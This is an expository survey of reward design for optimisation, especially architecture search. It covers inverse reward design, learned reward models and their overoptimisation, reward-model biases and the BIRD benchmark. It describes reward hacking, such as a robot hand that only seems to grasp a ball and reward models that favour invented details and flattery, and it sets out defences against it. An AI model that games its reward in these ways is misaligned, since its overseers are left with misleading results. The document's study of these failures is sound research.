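Designers usually write a reward with particular cases in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, proposes that a program should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended objective instead of taking it literally. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the underlying assumption that the designer has approximately solved the reward design problem, but only for the setting they were considering. For a robot, that setting is an environment such as a particular kitchen, and for architecture search it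 could be a pool of designs for a particular device.

Let $V$ be a possible intended objective, $R$ the written reward, $M$ the setting, and $x_R$ the design in $M$ that $R$ ranks highest. By Bayes' rule, the probability of $V$ given the written reward is

$$P(V \mid R, M) \;\propto\; P(V)\,\frac{e^{\beta V(x_R)}}{\sum_{R'} e^{\beta V(x_{R'})}}.$$

$P(V)$ is the probability of $V$ before anyone reads the reward. The fraction is the chance that a designer who wants $V$ would write $R$ out of all the rewards $R'$ they could have written. This chance is higher if $R$ selects a design that is good according to $V$. $\beta$ is how carefully we assume the designer chooses.

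Suppose there are only two possible rewards, each with a 50% probability of being the intended objective, and $\beta = 1$. The first reward is accuracy in percentage points. The second is accuracy minus one point for every 8 ms of latency.

The designer first considers a server, where the two available networks both take 40 ms and have accuracies of 93% and 90%. The designer writes the accuracy-only reward. The first network scores higher under both rewards, so the designer's choice of reward gives no evidence about whether latency matters, and the probabilities stay at 50%.

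The team then uses the same reward for a phone, to choose between A (94% at 80 ms) and B (92% at 40 ms). A scores higher on the literal reward. But if latency matters, A is worth 84 points and B is worth 87, so choosing A loses three points. Choosing B when latency doesn't matter loses two. Since the two objectives are equally likely, B is the better choice, though the program could also ask the designer.

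The result would be different if the designer had also considered the phone and still written the accuracy-only reward. A designer who cares only about accuracy would write it 88% of the time, compared with 5% for one who cares about latency. The probability that only accuracy matters would rise to 95%, and the program would pick A.

The method covers only objectives that someone has listed, so it can't represent uncertainty about interpretability if nobody thought of it. The sum in the formula also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to find the best design under every reward the designer could have written. A robot, for example, has to plan a new movement for each reward. An architecture search can avoid most of this computation if it has stored the measurements of its trained candidates, since ranking them again under another reward requires no training.

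### Writing a separate reward for each setting

A designer who writes one reward for several settings often finds that a change which fixes one setting breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each setting. Their method, independent reward design, then multiplies the evidence from all of them:

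$$P(V \mid R_1, \dots, R_N) \;\propto\; P(V)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(R_i \mid V, M_i).$$

In the example, the designer might write the accuracy-only reward for the server and the latency reward for the phone. The server reward provides no evidence about latency, so it does not contradict the phone reward. Together they give an 89% probability that latency matters.

Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward for each setting with writing a single reward for all of them. Thirty people set the weights for moving across a grid with different kinds of terrain, and 60 set four weights for a robot arm that had to keep a suitable distance from a person, a vase and a table. They adjusted the weights with sliders until the program produced a path they had been shown. Writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average. In new settings, the result of combining them had 70% less regret, which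 is the amount by which the chosen path falls short of the best one. In the grid study, people rated the speed and ease of writing separate rewards at 5.5, compared with 2.4 for the single reward.

Part of the improvement could have come from treating rewards as evidence, so the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single reward. This reduced its regret, but separate rewards still did better.

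The method clearly saved time with five settings, but the saving was not statistically significant with three, seven or nine. Its advantage was largest when each setting contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. When every setting contained all five, people had to think about every weight each time, and the two methods did about equally well.

Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that showing people the desired path made the task easier than real reward design. An architecture team would have to decide for itself which design is best. It could start with a pool of networks that differ only in accuracy and latency, then move to a pool whose networks differ only in accuracy and memory.

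### Finding settings where plausible rewards disagree

Some settings are a waste of the designer's time, as the server was in the example. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the program choose the next setting. It keeps a sample of objectives that fit the rewards written so far. It then considers a random set of possible settings and calculates how much the designer's next reward would be expected to narrow down the objectives in each case:

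$$I(M) = H[V] - \mathbb{E}\big[H[V \mid R, M]\big].$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely objectives have an entropy of one bit. In the example, asking about the server would provide 0 bits, because both objectives lead to the same network. Asking about the phone would provide about 0.6 bits, so the program would ask about the phone.

He and Dragan tested the method, Assisted Reward Design, on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and distance from other cars. With simulated designers, choosing the most informative scenes worked better than choosing scenes at random or choosing those with the closest cars and obstacles. Some of the useful scenes looked easy. In one, the road was nearly empty, but the car still crashed when it optimised the reward.

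Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then wrote rewards over four rounds. The researchers counted how often the resulting cars failed any of seven checks in new scenes, for example by colliding, leaving the road or stopping. Informative scenes led to the fewest failures. The experts also rated some scenes highly as edge cases even though the car passed every check, such as when it narrowly missed another vehicle, and a search for failed checks would have missed these scenes.

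For architecture search, the program could look through the stored candidates for two networks that plausible rewards rank in opposite orders, then ask the designer which should rank higher. This would catch some errors in the reward before a search exploits them. He and Dragan still assume that the available features can express the right reward. Designers can add a feature during the process, but only if they notice it is missing.

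### Criticising a result in words

An engineer who notices a missing criterion can describe it to a language model, which can add it to the reward. *Text2Reward* (2023) trains robots this way. A person writes a goal, such as pushing a chair to a marked position. The language model reads a short Python description of the robot's surroundings and writes code that calculates the reward. After training, the person watches the learned behaviour and describes what went wrong or what they would prefer. The language model then revises the code, and training starts again.

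On 13 of 17 tasks in which a robot moved objects, the generated rewards did about as well as or better than rewards that experts had carefully tuned, in both success rate and learning speed. This comparison doesn't show how much the comments contributed, since the first version of a reward may already have been good.

*REvolve* (2024) uses both people's preferences and their comments. It keeps a population of reward programs, and GPT-4 produces new ones by changing a program or combining two. People's preferences are converted into fitness scores that determine which programs survive, and their comments guide what GPT-4 emphasises in the next version. Human feedback therefore replaces the separate task score that Eureka needs, which suits a team that has no formula for what it wants.

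In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes rewards for a racing game from text instructions. A second model, which can interpret images, compares the results, and people add their own feedback. The system produced drivers competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent, as well as new styles of driving.

Suppose an engineer reviews a network and writes, "I can't tell which layer causes the mistakes." The language model has to turn this into something a program can measure. It might add a bonus for introspectability or a penalty for the number of layers, but either could be a poor proxy for what the engineer meant. If it adds a reward term after every complaint, it may also count the same fault twice.

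Unlike someone working with a reward learned by a neural network, the engineer can read the new line of code. They can also apply the revised reward to candidates the search has already trained and check whether the new ranking makes sense. In robot training, people usually have to wait for a new policy before they can tell whether their comment helped.

### Scoring a reward before using it

The measure of agreement that Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, makes this check more systematic. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did. The full formula allows for ties:

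$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ and $Q$ count agreements and disagreements, as before. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that only the person ties. Suppose a person ranks three networks, and the reward agrees on two pairs but scores the two networks in the third pair equally because it ignores the criterion that separates them. The coefficient is then $2/\sqrt{3 \times 2} \approx 0.82$.

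The coefficient weights every pair equally, so a high score can hide a serious fault. The driving reward favoured a car that crashed on 10% of its trips over a parked one, but it scored 0.67 because it agreed with a sensible person on the other five pairs. Looking at which pairs the reward and the person rank differently is more useful here than the score alone. In the 2025 study, 73% of the practitioners preferred to have a plot of the two rankings alongside the score.

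Those practitioners, who were choosing between finished rewards, also took about half as long on average when they had the score. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and it doesn't include the time needed to rank the trajectories. The ranking can be short, at least in a simple task, where scores based on 12 trajectories correlated closely with scores based on 1,200.

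Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting all eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, 15 of which were shown to the participants. All the participants could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

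Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five participants. The standard error for the five was also 20 points so, allowing for rounding, one of them must have written a reward that nearly always worked and the other four must have written rewards that nearly always failed. The result favours the coefficient but depends on very few people. Those who saw the coefficient reported 30% less mental workload but still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 without it.

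The researchers therefore also had a program set the weights. It maximises the average of

$$y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(R_1 - R_2)\big)$$

over all the comparisons, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards of the two options, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if they preferred the second, and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity to small differences. Each term is close to 1 for clear agreement and close to −1 for clear disagreement. Using all 148 comparisons, the program found weights that led to successful landings 70% of the time, about as good as the participants who had the coefficient. The usual Bradley–Terry fit reached 50%, but the difference was not significant. The simulator's original reward reached 100%, so learning from the comparisons still left a large gap.

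This method, Soft-TAC, also limits how much any one answer can affect the weights. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the penalty for a confident wrong prediction has no upper limit, so a few answers that the formula can't fit may change the weights a lot. Muslimani, Du and colleagues learned a reward for fast driving in the Gran Turismo game from comparisons of lap times. Soft-TAC gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0 and led to an average lap time of 271 seconds, compared with 0.5 and 278 seconds for the usual Bradley–Terry fit. Limiting the influence of answers that don't fit helps if they are mistakes. But if a team has a firm deadline that the formula can't represent, its sensible answers wouldn't fit either, and the program might largely ignore them.

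### What people can convey in a minute

The studies used different tasks and rarely timed people in comparable ways, but we can still compare how much information each kind of answer could convey. A comparison conveys at most one bit. If it takes 30 seconds, feedback that conveys more than one bit can take longer and still provide as much information per minute.

| Feedback | Most it can convey | Longest it can take to match a 30-second comparison |
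|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two designs | 1 bit | 30 seconds |
| Improvement request, 2 criteria | 1 bit | 30 seconds |
| Improvement request, 10 criteria | 3.3 bits | 100 seconds |
| Choosing the best of 8 designs | 3 bits | 90 seconds |
| Ranking 8 designs | 15.3 bits | 7.6 minutes |

These are upper limits, and real answers convey less information if the program could already predict them or if people make mistakes. An improvement request looks promising when there are many criteria, partly because the person has to study only one design, but Ozaki and colleagues did not test its timing with real people.

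In the formula for inverse reward design, the written reward matters only through the design it selects. When the pool of designs is small, writing a reward therefore gives the program little more information than pointing at a design, even if the designer spends ten minutes adjusting weights until the right one of eight networks is selected. For a robot, the designer can't look through every possible movement and point at the best one, so writing a reward may be the most practical way to show what they want.

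Ratner and colleagues have the clearest evidence about human time, since their participants finished in about half the time and got better results. They also found that people finished quickly in settings where many different rewards produced the right path, but those settings revealed less about which reward was correct, so a team that chooses easy settings to save time may need more of them.

Steering is harder to justify on time alone. Tyagi and colleagues' experts used 0.6 to 0.9 GPU-days, roughly one GPU-day less than the automated search. On eight GPUs, a steered search would take two to three hours. If an expert had to watch throughout, the GPU-day saved may be worth less than the expert's time.

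A written comment has no fixed limit on what it can convey. "This network uses too much memory" takes a few seconds to write, and if the reward has no term for memory, it may be more useful than hundreds of comparisons that the program can model only in terms of accuracy and latency. Checking a newly added memory term takes longer. Before starting another search, the engineer could rank a dozen stored networks with different memory use and see whether the revised reward ranks them the same way.

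## When the learned reward or the judge is wrong too

A reward learned from people's answers is often a neural network, and it has to predict what people would think of designs they have never seen. A search can exploit mistakes in the learned reward just as it exploits mistakes in a handwritten formula.

Most of the evidence comes from work on language models, where researchers call the learned reward a reward model. It takes a question and a response and scores the response. The candidates are pieces of text instead of networks, so researchers can generate and score millions of them.

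### Where the errors come from

The simplest cause is too few human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models of any size predicted preferences little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. At 30 seconds each, 2,000 comparisons would take a person about 17 hours. A reward with only one or two adjustable weights needs far fewer comparisons, but it can express only the preferences that its formula allows.

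People also make mistakes. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people who compared clips of video games chose wrongly 5% to 10% of the time. These errors had little effect in most games but did significant harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge. Using several raters reduces random mistakes. If each rater picks the better of two designs 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Voting doesn't help when raters want different things. If half the team wants a small network and the other half wants one with clearly separated parts, the learned reward may be a compromise that suits neither half.

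Some faults are invisible to every rater. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The raters answered honestly, but their answers rewarded the appearance of a grasp.

A learned reward can fail on candidates unlike the ones people rated. If longer answers were always better in the rated sample, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a search will then produce extremely long answers.

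Teams usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with human choices held out of its training. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, reported that this agreement was often only 60% to 75%. Even high agreement would be weak evidence that the reward model judges unusual candidates well, because the held-out choices usually come from the same sample as the training choices. Lambert and Calandra also criticised the common assumption that a model must be improving if its reward is rising.

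### Collecting answers during training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed early on that it matters when people are asked for their preferences. Simulated robots and game-playing agents were trained without the task's own reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one they preferred. A neural network learned a reward from these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, while the agent trained on the latest version of that reward. As the agent's behaviour changed, people compared clips of the new behaviour.

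With 700 human answers, the robots did nearly as well on most tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Each answer took three to five seconds, so all 700 took less than an hour. The researchers also used 900 answers to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, although they had no formula for scoring a backflip.

They then tried collecting all the answers at the start of training, with poor results. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same movements. The reward learned from the early clips covered only part of the task, and nobody corrected it once the agent began to exploit what it left out.

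Christiano and colleagues took some precautions that also suit architecture search. They trained several reward networks on different random samples of the answers and averaged their predictions, holding back about 37% of the answers from each network to check for overfitting. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the effect of any one careless answer on the reward.

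### True quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a search optimises a fixed learned reward more strongly. Asking people to judge every result would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the smaller models and recorded the gold reward.

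One of their two search methods, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. A random architecture search does the same with designs. To measure how far this moves the result from an ordinary response, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

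With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold reward closely followed the formula

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much the search gains at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the learned reward becomes misleading. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold reward changes as follows.

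| Candidates | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, searching 60,000 candidates gives a worse result than searching 10. The winner's learned reward keeps rising as the search grows, so the team would see no sign of the problem.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, their other method, the best fit was $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak.

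Normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because the winner's true value would still rise with the size of the search, as in the earlier derivation. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the search moves to responses unlike those in the training data. They also found that penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the best gold reward at a given distance.

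The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would be different for an architecture search, and nobody can infer them from these experiments. The gold reward also leaves out human errors, such as preferring a robot that only seems to grasp the ball.

### How far a given number of answers can take a search

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have now proposed one. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and every candidate is eligible, they prove that the average gain from a search is at most

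$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1+2M)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence and $M$ is the number of comparisons. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit.

The second term arises because 300 comparisons involve at most 600 designs. The proof treats designs as unrelated, so the answers give no information about any other design, and a team can at most find the best of those 600. By this formula, 300 comparisons limit the gain to about 3.6 standard deviations. With 300 times as many comparisons (90,000), the limit is 4.9, only 38% higher.

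For best-of-$n$, the two terms are equal when $n$ is roughly five times the number of comparisons. A team with 300 comparisons would reach the limit set by its labels at about 1,600 candidates, and more searching could not raise that limit. This is a rough guide at best, because real designs resemble each other. People's answers about some designs can help predict the quality of others, so the team may do better than the formula implies.

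Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain over all search sizes, $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80.3%. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the finding that returns diminish very quickly.

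### Refitting the reward over several rounds

A team can also stop the search, ask people about the new candidates and refit the reward. Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \ln k$. By that formula, the second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$.

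In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with small language models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest model's responses, trained a new reward model and optimised the language model against it. The gap between the learned and gold rewards narrowed with each round, and for most versions of the method the gains levelled off after three. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

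Training each reward model on the answers from every round worked better than using only the newest answers or a sample of the same size. Restarting the language model from its original state each round also worked best. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, the language model did not recover from early over-optimisation. An architecture search could have the same problem if it starts a new round with a population full of designs that exploited the old reward.

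### Biases in a leading reward model

Reward models have improved since these early experiments. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of reward models whose 1.7-billion-parameter version beat a 70-billion-parameter model on most benchmarks. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested the eight-billion-parameter version, Skywork-V2-8B, for hidden preferences when it ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

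In an evolutionary search, a language model looks at responses and their scores and suggests features that the reward model might score highly. For each feature, another model rewrites responses to make pairs that differ mainly in that feature. The search measures how much the feature raises the reward and how often a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the version with the feature. It keeps features that raise the reward but make the judge less likely to choose a response, and asks a language model for variations on them.

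One line of the search tried spelling mistakes and then repeated words, both of which lowered the reward. It then tried extra spaces between words, which raised the reward, and ended with triple spacing. On questions about political opinions, Skywork-V2-8B tended to score a response higher if its words were separated by three spaces.

The researchers also found through the search that the learned reward favours invented content. When users asked about events that never happened, false but plausible details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average. For comparison, bold text raised it by 0.4 points across a broad set of questions. The judge preferred the answer with invented details only 16% of the time.

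In a final test on new questions, Wang and colleagues confirmed 10 of 17 suspected biases. A model judged which features were undesirable, so the list depends partly on its judgments, although the researchers had removed features they did not consider undesirable. One of the ten is advising people who believe in a conspiracy theory to talk to a mental health professional if the topic distresses them, and some people would want that advice.

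Biases can also appear in only some situations. The reward model had almost no preference for lists across the broad set of questions but strongly preferred them in how-to guides. A learned reward for networks might similarly look unbiased across a whole search space but still favour an irrelevant feature in very deep networks.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including this one. They found that biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to remove them. They also found that the models were biased towards the writing style of particular language models and were affected by the order of the answers.

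Some of these biases exaggerate people's real tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the measured bias towards longer responses was 60% for reward models and 34% for people. Further training on pairs that differed in length, jargon or vagueness reduced the reward models' figure to 45%, with little loss on a general benchmark. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts only the last layer of a reward model and improved average scores on three tests of bias by 7 to 18 percentage points. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases in explanations of the reward model's choices, then retrains the model to resist them. These methods help with known biases, but a new search may find others.

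An architecture team may benefit most from attacking the learned reward before relying on it. The team could run a short search for small changes to a network that raise the reward, such as renaming modules or adding blocks that do nothing. People would then check whether any of the changes were real improvements.

### The BIRD benchmark

Researchers have many methods for improving a reward by trial and error, but usually test them under different conditions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, introduces a benchmark called BIRD that runs them all in the same loop. As in Eureka, a language model writes a batch of rewards for a simulated robot. The program then trains a policy with each reward and returns feedback for the next batch. The methods differ in how they write, check, score and select the rewards.

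The researchers compared six published methods on 21 tasks. Nearly all of them were allowed eight rewards per round for five rounds, or 40 trained policies. CARD used about a tenth of that training. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and did worse than a method called RDA on the fourth. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

This result doesn't test REvolve's use of human feedback, because the researchers ran an automated version that ranked rewards by the benchmark's own measures. RDA, the only one of the six methods that never used those measures during the search, ranked rewards by showing video frames to a model that judges images.

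The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most from its own reward during training, instead of the last version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by whether their policies completed the task
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its conversation.

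With 30 tests, perhaps one of these results is due to chance. But many ideas that were more elaborate, including several of the researchers' own, made no clear difference. The researchers added five simple choices to RDA, and the resulting method beat every published one except REvolve, still without using the benchmark's measures during the search. A version that did use them beat REvolve too.

These comparisons depend on the benchmark scores, so the researchers also checked whether the scores matched human judgment. Two of them watched 257 short clips and rated how fully the robot completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the robot to do the task. They did not know which method produced each clip.

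| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating of completion | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm moving objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robot caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (humanoid walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

A rank correlation of 1 means people and the benchmark put the clips in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Agreement was good when the result was easy to see, such as a pressed button. On the care tasks, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark did, because the arm often looked well placed and the camera was too far away to show whether it touched the patient. One robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the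 weight of 300 kg.

On HumanoidBench, the reference reward supplied with the task was too generous. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. This shows that the reference reward was at fault, and that the learning algorithm hadn't just happened to find strange policies.

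The two raters agreed well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83, but less well on naturalness, at 0.54. They had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness, so the naturalness correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the difference between the two correlations could be chance. Both raters were also co-authors who knew the study's purpose. The finding about the nine policies is more reliable, since few people would mistake hopping backwards for walking.

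Interpretability is probably more like naturalness than completion, because engineers may expect different things from an understandable network. Before fitting any reward, a team could check how much engineers agree by having two of them independently rate the same 50 designs. If the ratings hardly agree, the team should define the criterion more clearly or learn a separate reward for each engineer.

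### Replacing people with model judges

Model judges save a lot of time. The main BIRD experiments trained more than 50,000 policies, and a person spending a minute on each would need over 900 hours. A model judge can also apply the same instructions to every candidate without fatigue.

In that study, the model judge was about as accurate as the human raters on poor policies. On policies with high benchmark scores, its ratings differed from the benchmark by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The sample was small, but if the pattern is real, it is a serious problem for a search, because the judge would be least reliable on the candidates it is most important to tell apart.

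The judge also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid what mattered. The researchers discovered this only when people watched the clips, and then made new ones from better angles. A second model given the same clips would probably not have helped. A judge of networks could have the same problem if it is given the code and a few visualisations but not the images that the network gets wrong.

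Adding more judges helps only with the errors they don't share. If each judge's error has variance $s^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ judges has an error variance of

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten judges reduces the error variance by only 36%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 40%. Judges based on the same language model, or on models with similar training, may well have highly correlated errors. In the BIRD experiments, the same model, Claude Opus 5, wrote the rewards and judged the videos, so it may have made the same assumptions about the task in both roles.

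People and models can also divide the work. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes DxHF, an interface in which a language model splits two long answers into separate claims and links the similar ones, and a person then chooses between the answers. For networks, a model could list the differences between two designs and link each one to test results. The engineer would still choose, but should be able to open the original designs in case the model left out something important.

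In the BIRD data, ratings that people gave with high confidence were closest to the benchmark on average, but low-confidence ratings were no worse than medium-confidence ones. This gives little support for saving effort by rechecking only the ratings that people were unsure about. Rechecking everything below high confidence, along with a random sample of high-confidence ratings, would probably be better.

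### A working loop

These results suggest the following loop for architecture search with a reward learned from people. Nobody appears to have tested this exact loop on architectures, and the numbers are only examples.

1. Choose about 100 trained designs that vary as much as possible, including unusual and poor ones. Ask people to compare them, and have at least two people answer some of the same questions to measure how far they agree. Keep one group of raters out of this step.
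2. Fit several versions of the learned reward to different random samples of the answers. Check each version on answers that it wasn't fitted to.
3. Run a short search, of perhaps 500 candidates, and save every design and its measurements.
4. Take the 20 designs with the highest learned reward. Ask the held-out raters to compare them with the top 20 from the previous round, or with good designs from the first sample if this is the first round. Don't tell the raters which is which.
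5. Have the other raters compare the new winners with each other and with older designs, and look for anything the winners have in common that might have fooled the reward.
6. Add the answers from step 5 to all the earlier ones and refit the reward from scratch. Rescore the saved designs, and start the next search from the original population plus any designs that people have confirmed are good.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the held-out raters no longer prefer the new winners. Then choose the design that people liked best in any round, which may not come from the last one.

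The loop needs a threshold for step 7. Suppose the held-out raters make 100 comparisons, which takes about 50 minutes at 30 seconds each. If the new designs are no better than the old ones, they should win about 50 times, with a standard error of 5. The team could continue only if the new designs win at least 60 times, which would happen by luck about 3% of the time. But if the new designs are slightly better, so that people prefer them 55% of the time, they would pass only about 18% of the time. A team with more rater time could use 400 comparisons, or run one more round after the first failure.

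The team should not use the learned reward to decide when to stop, because it can keep rising after the designs have begun to get worse. A sharp rise in learned reward without better human ratings is a sign that the search has found a flaw in the reward. The team should then look at the winning designs before collecting more answers, since the reward may lack a criterion that more comparisons cannot supply.

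### Uncertainty penalties and held-out raters

Fitting several versions of the reward gives a rough measure of how uncertain it is. The search can then rank designs by

$$\bar{R} - c\,s,$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average prediction, $s$ is the standard deviation between versions and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an unfamiliar design has an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, while a familiar one has an average of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Without a penalty the unfamiliar design wins. With $c = 1$ it scores 5 and the familiar one scores 6.

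The penalty protects against designs that score highly only because the reward's estimate is unreliable. It can also reject a good new design, so the team should send some of the uncertain designs to raters. The penalty doesn't protect against an error that all the versions share. If every rater in the first sample liked tidy pictures, every version of the reward will score tidy pictures higher, with little uncertainty.

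Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the latest one. Using the lowest score any of them gave, a stricter kind of penalty, worked much better with larger reward models than with smaller ones. With the larger models, it worked almost as well as training one reward model on all the answers. A penalty is therefore probably less useful than new answers about the designs the search is producing.

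Held-out raters protect against a reward that has learned the habits of particular people. If one engineer always prefers networks with few layers, the search will produce such networks, and that engineer will keep approving them. Someone whose answers never went into the reward can judge whether they are easier to understand. The protection weakens if the team keeps consulting the same held-out raters, because the team will tend to keep whatever those raters like. It should therefore bring in new people for the final choice.

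Held-out raters can't detect a fault that nobody can see during the review. For that, the team needs a different kind of test, such as planting a known fault in each finalist and timing how long engineers take to find it.
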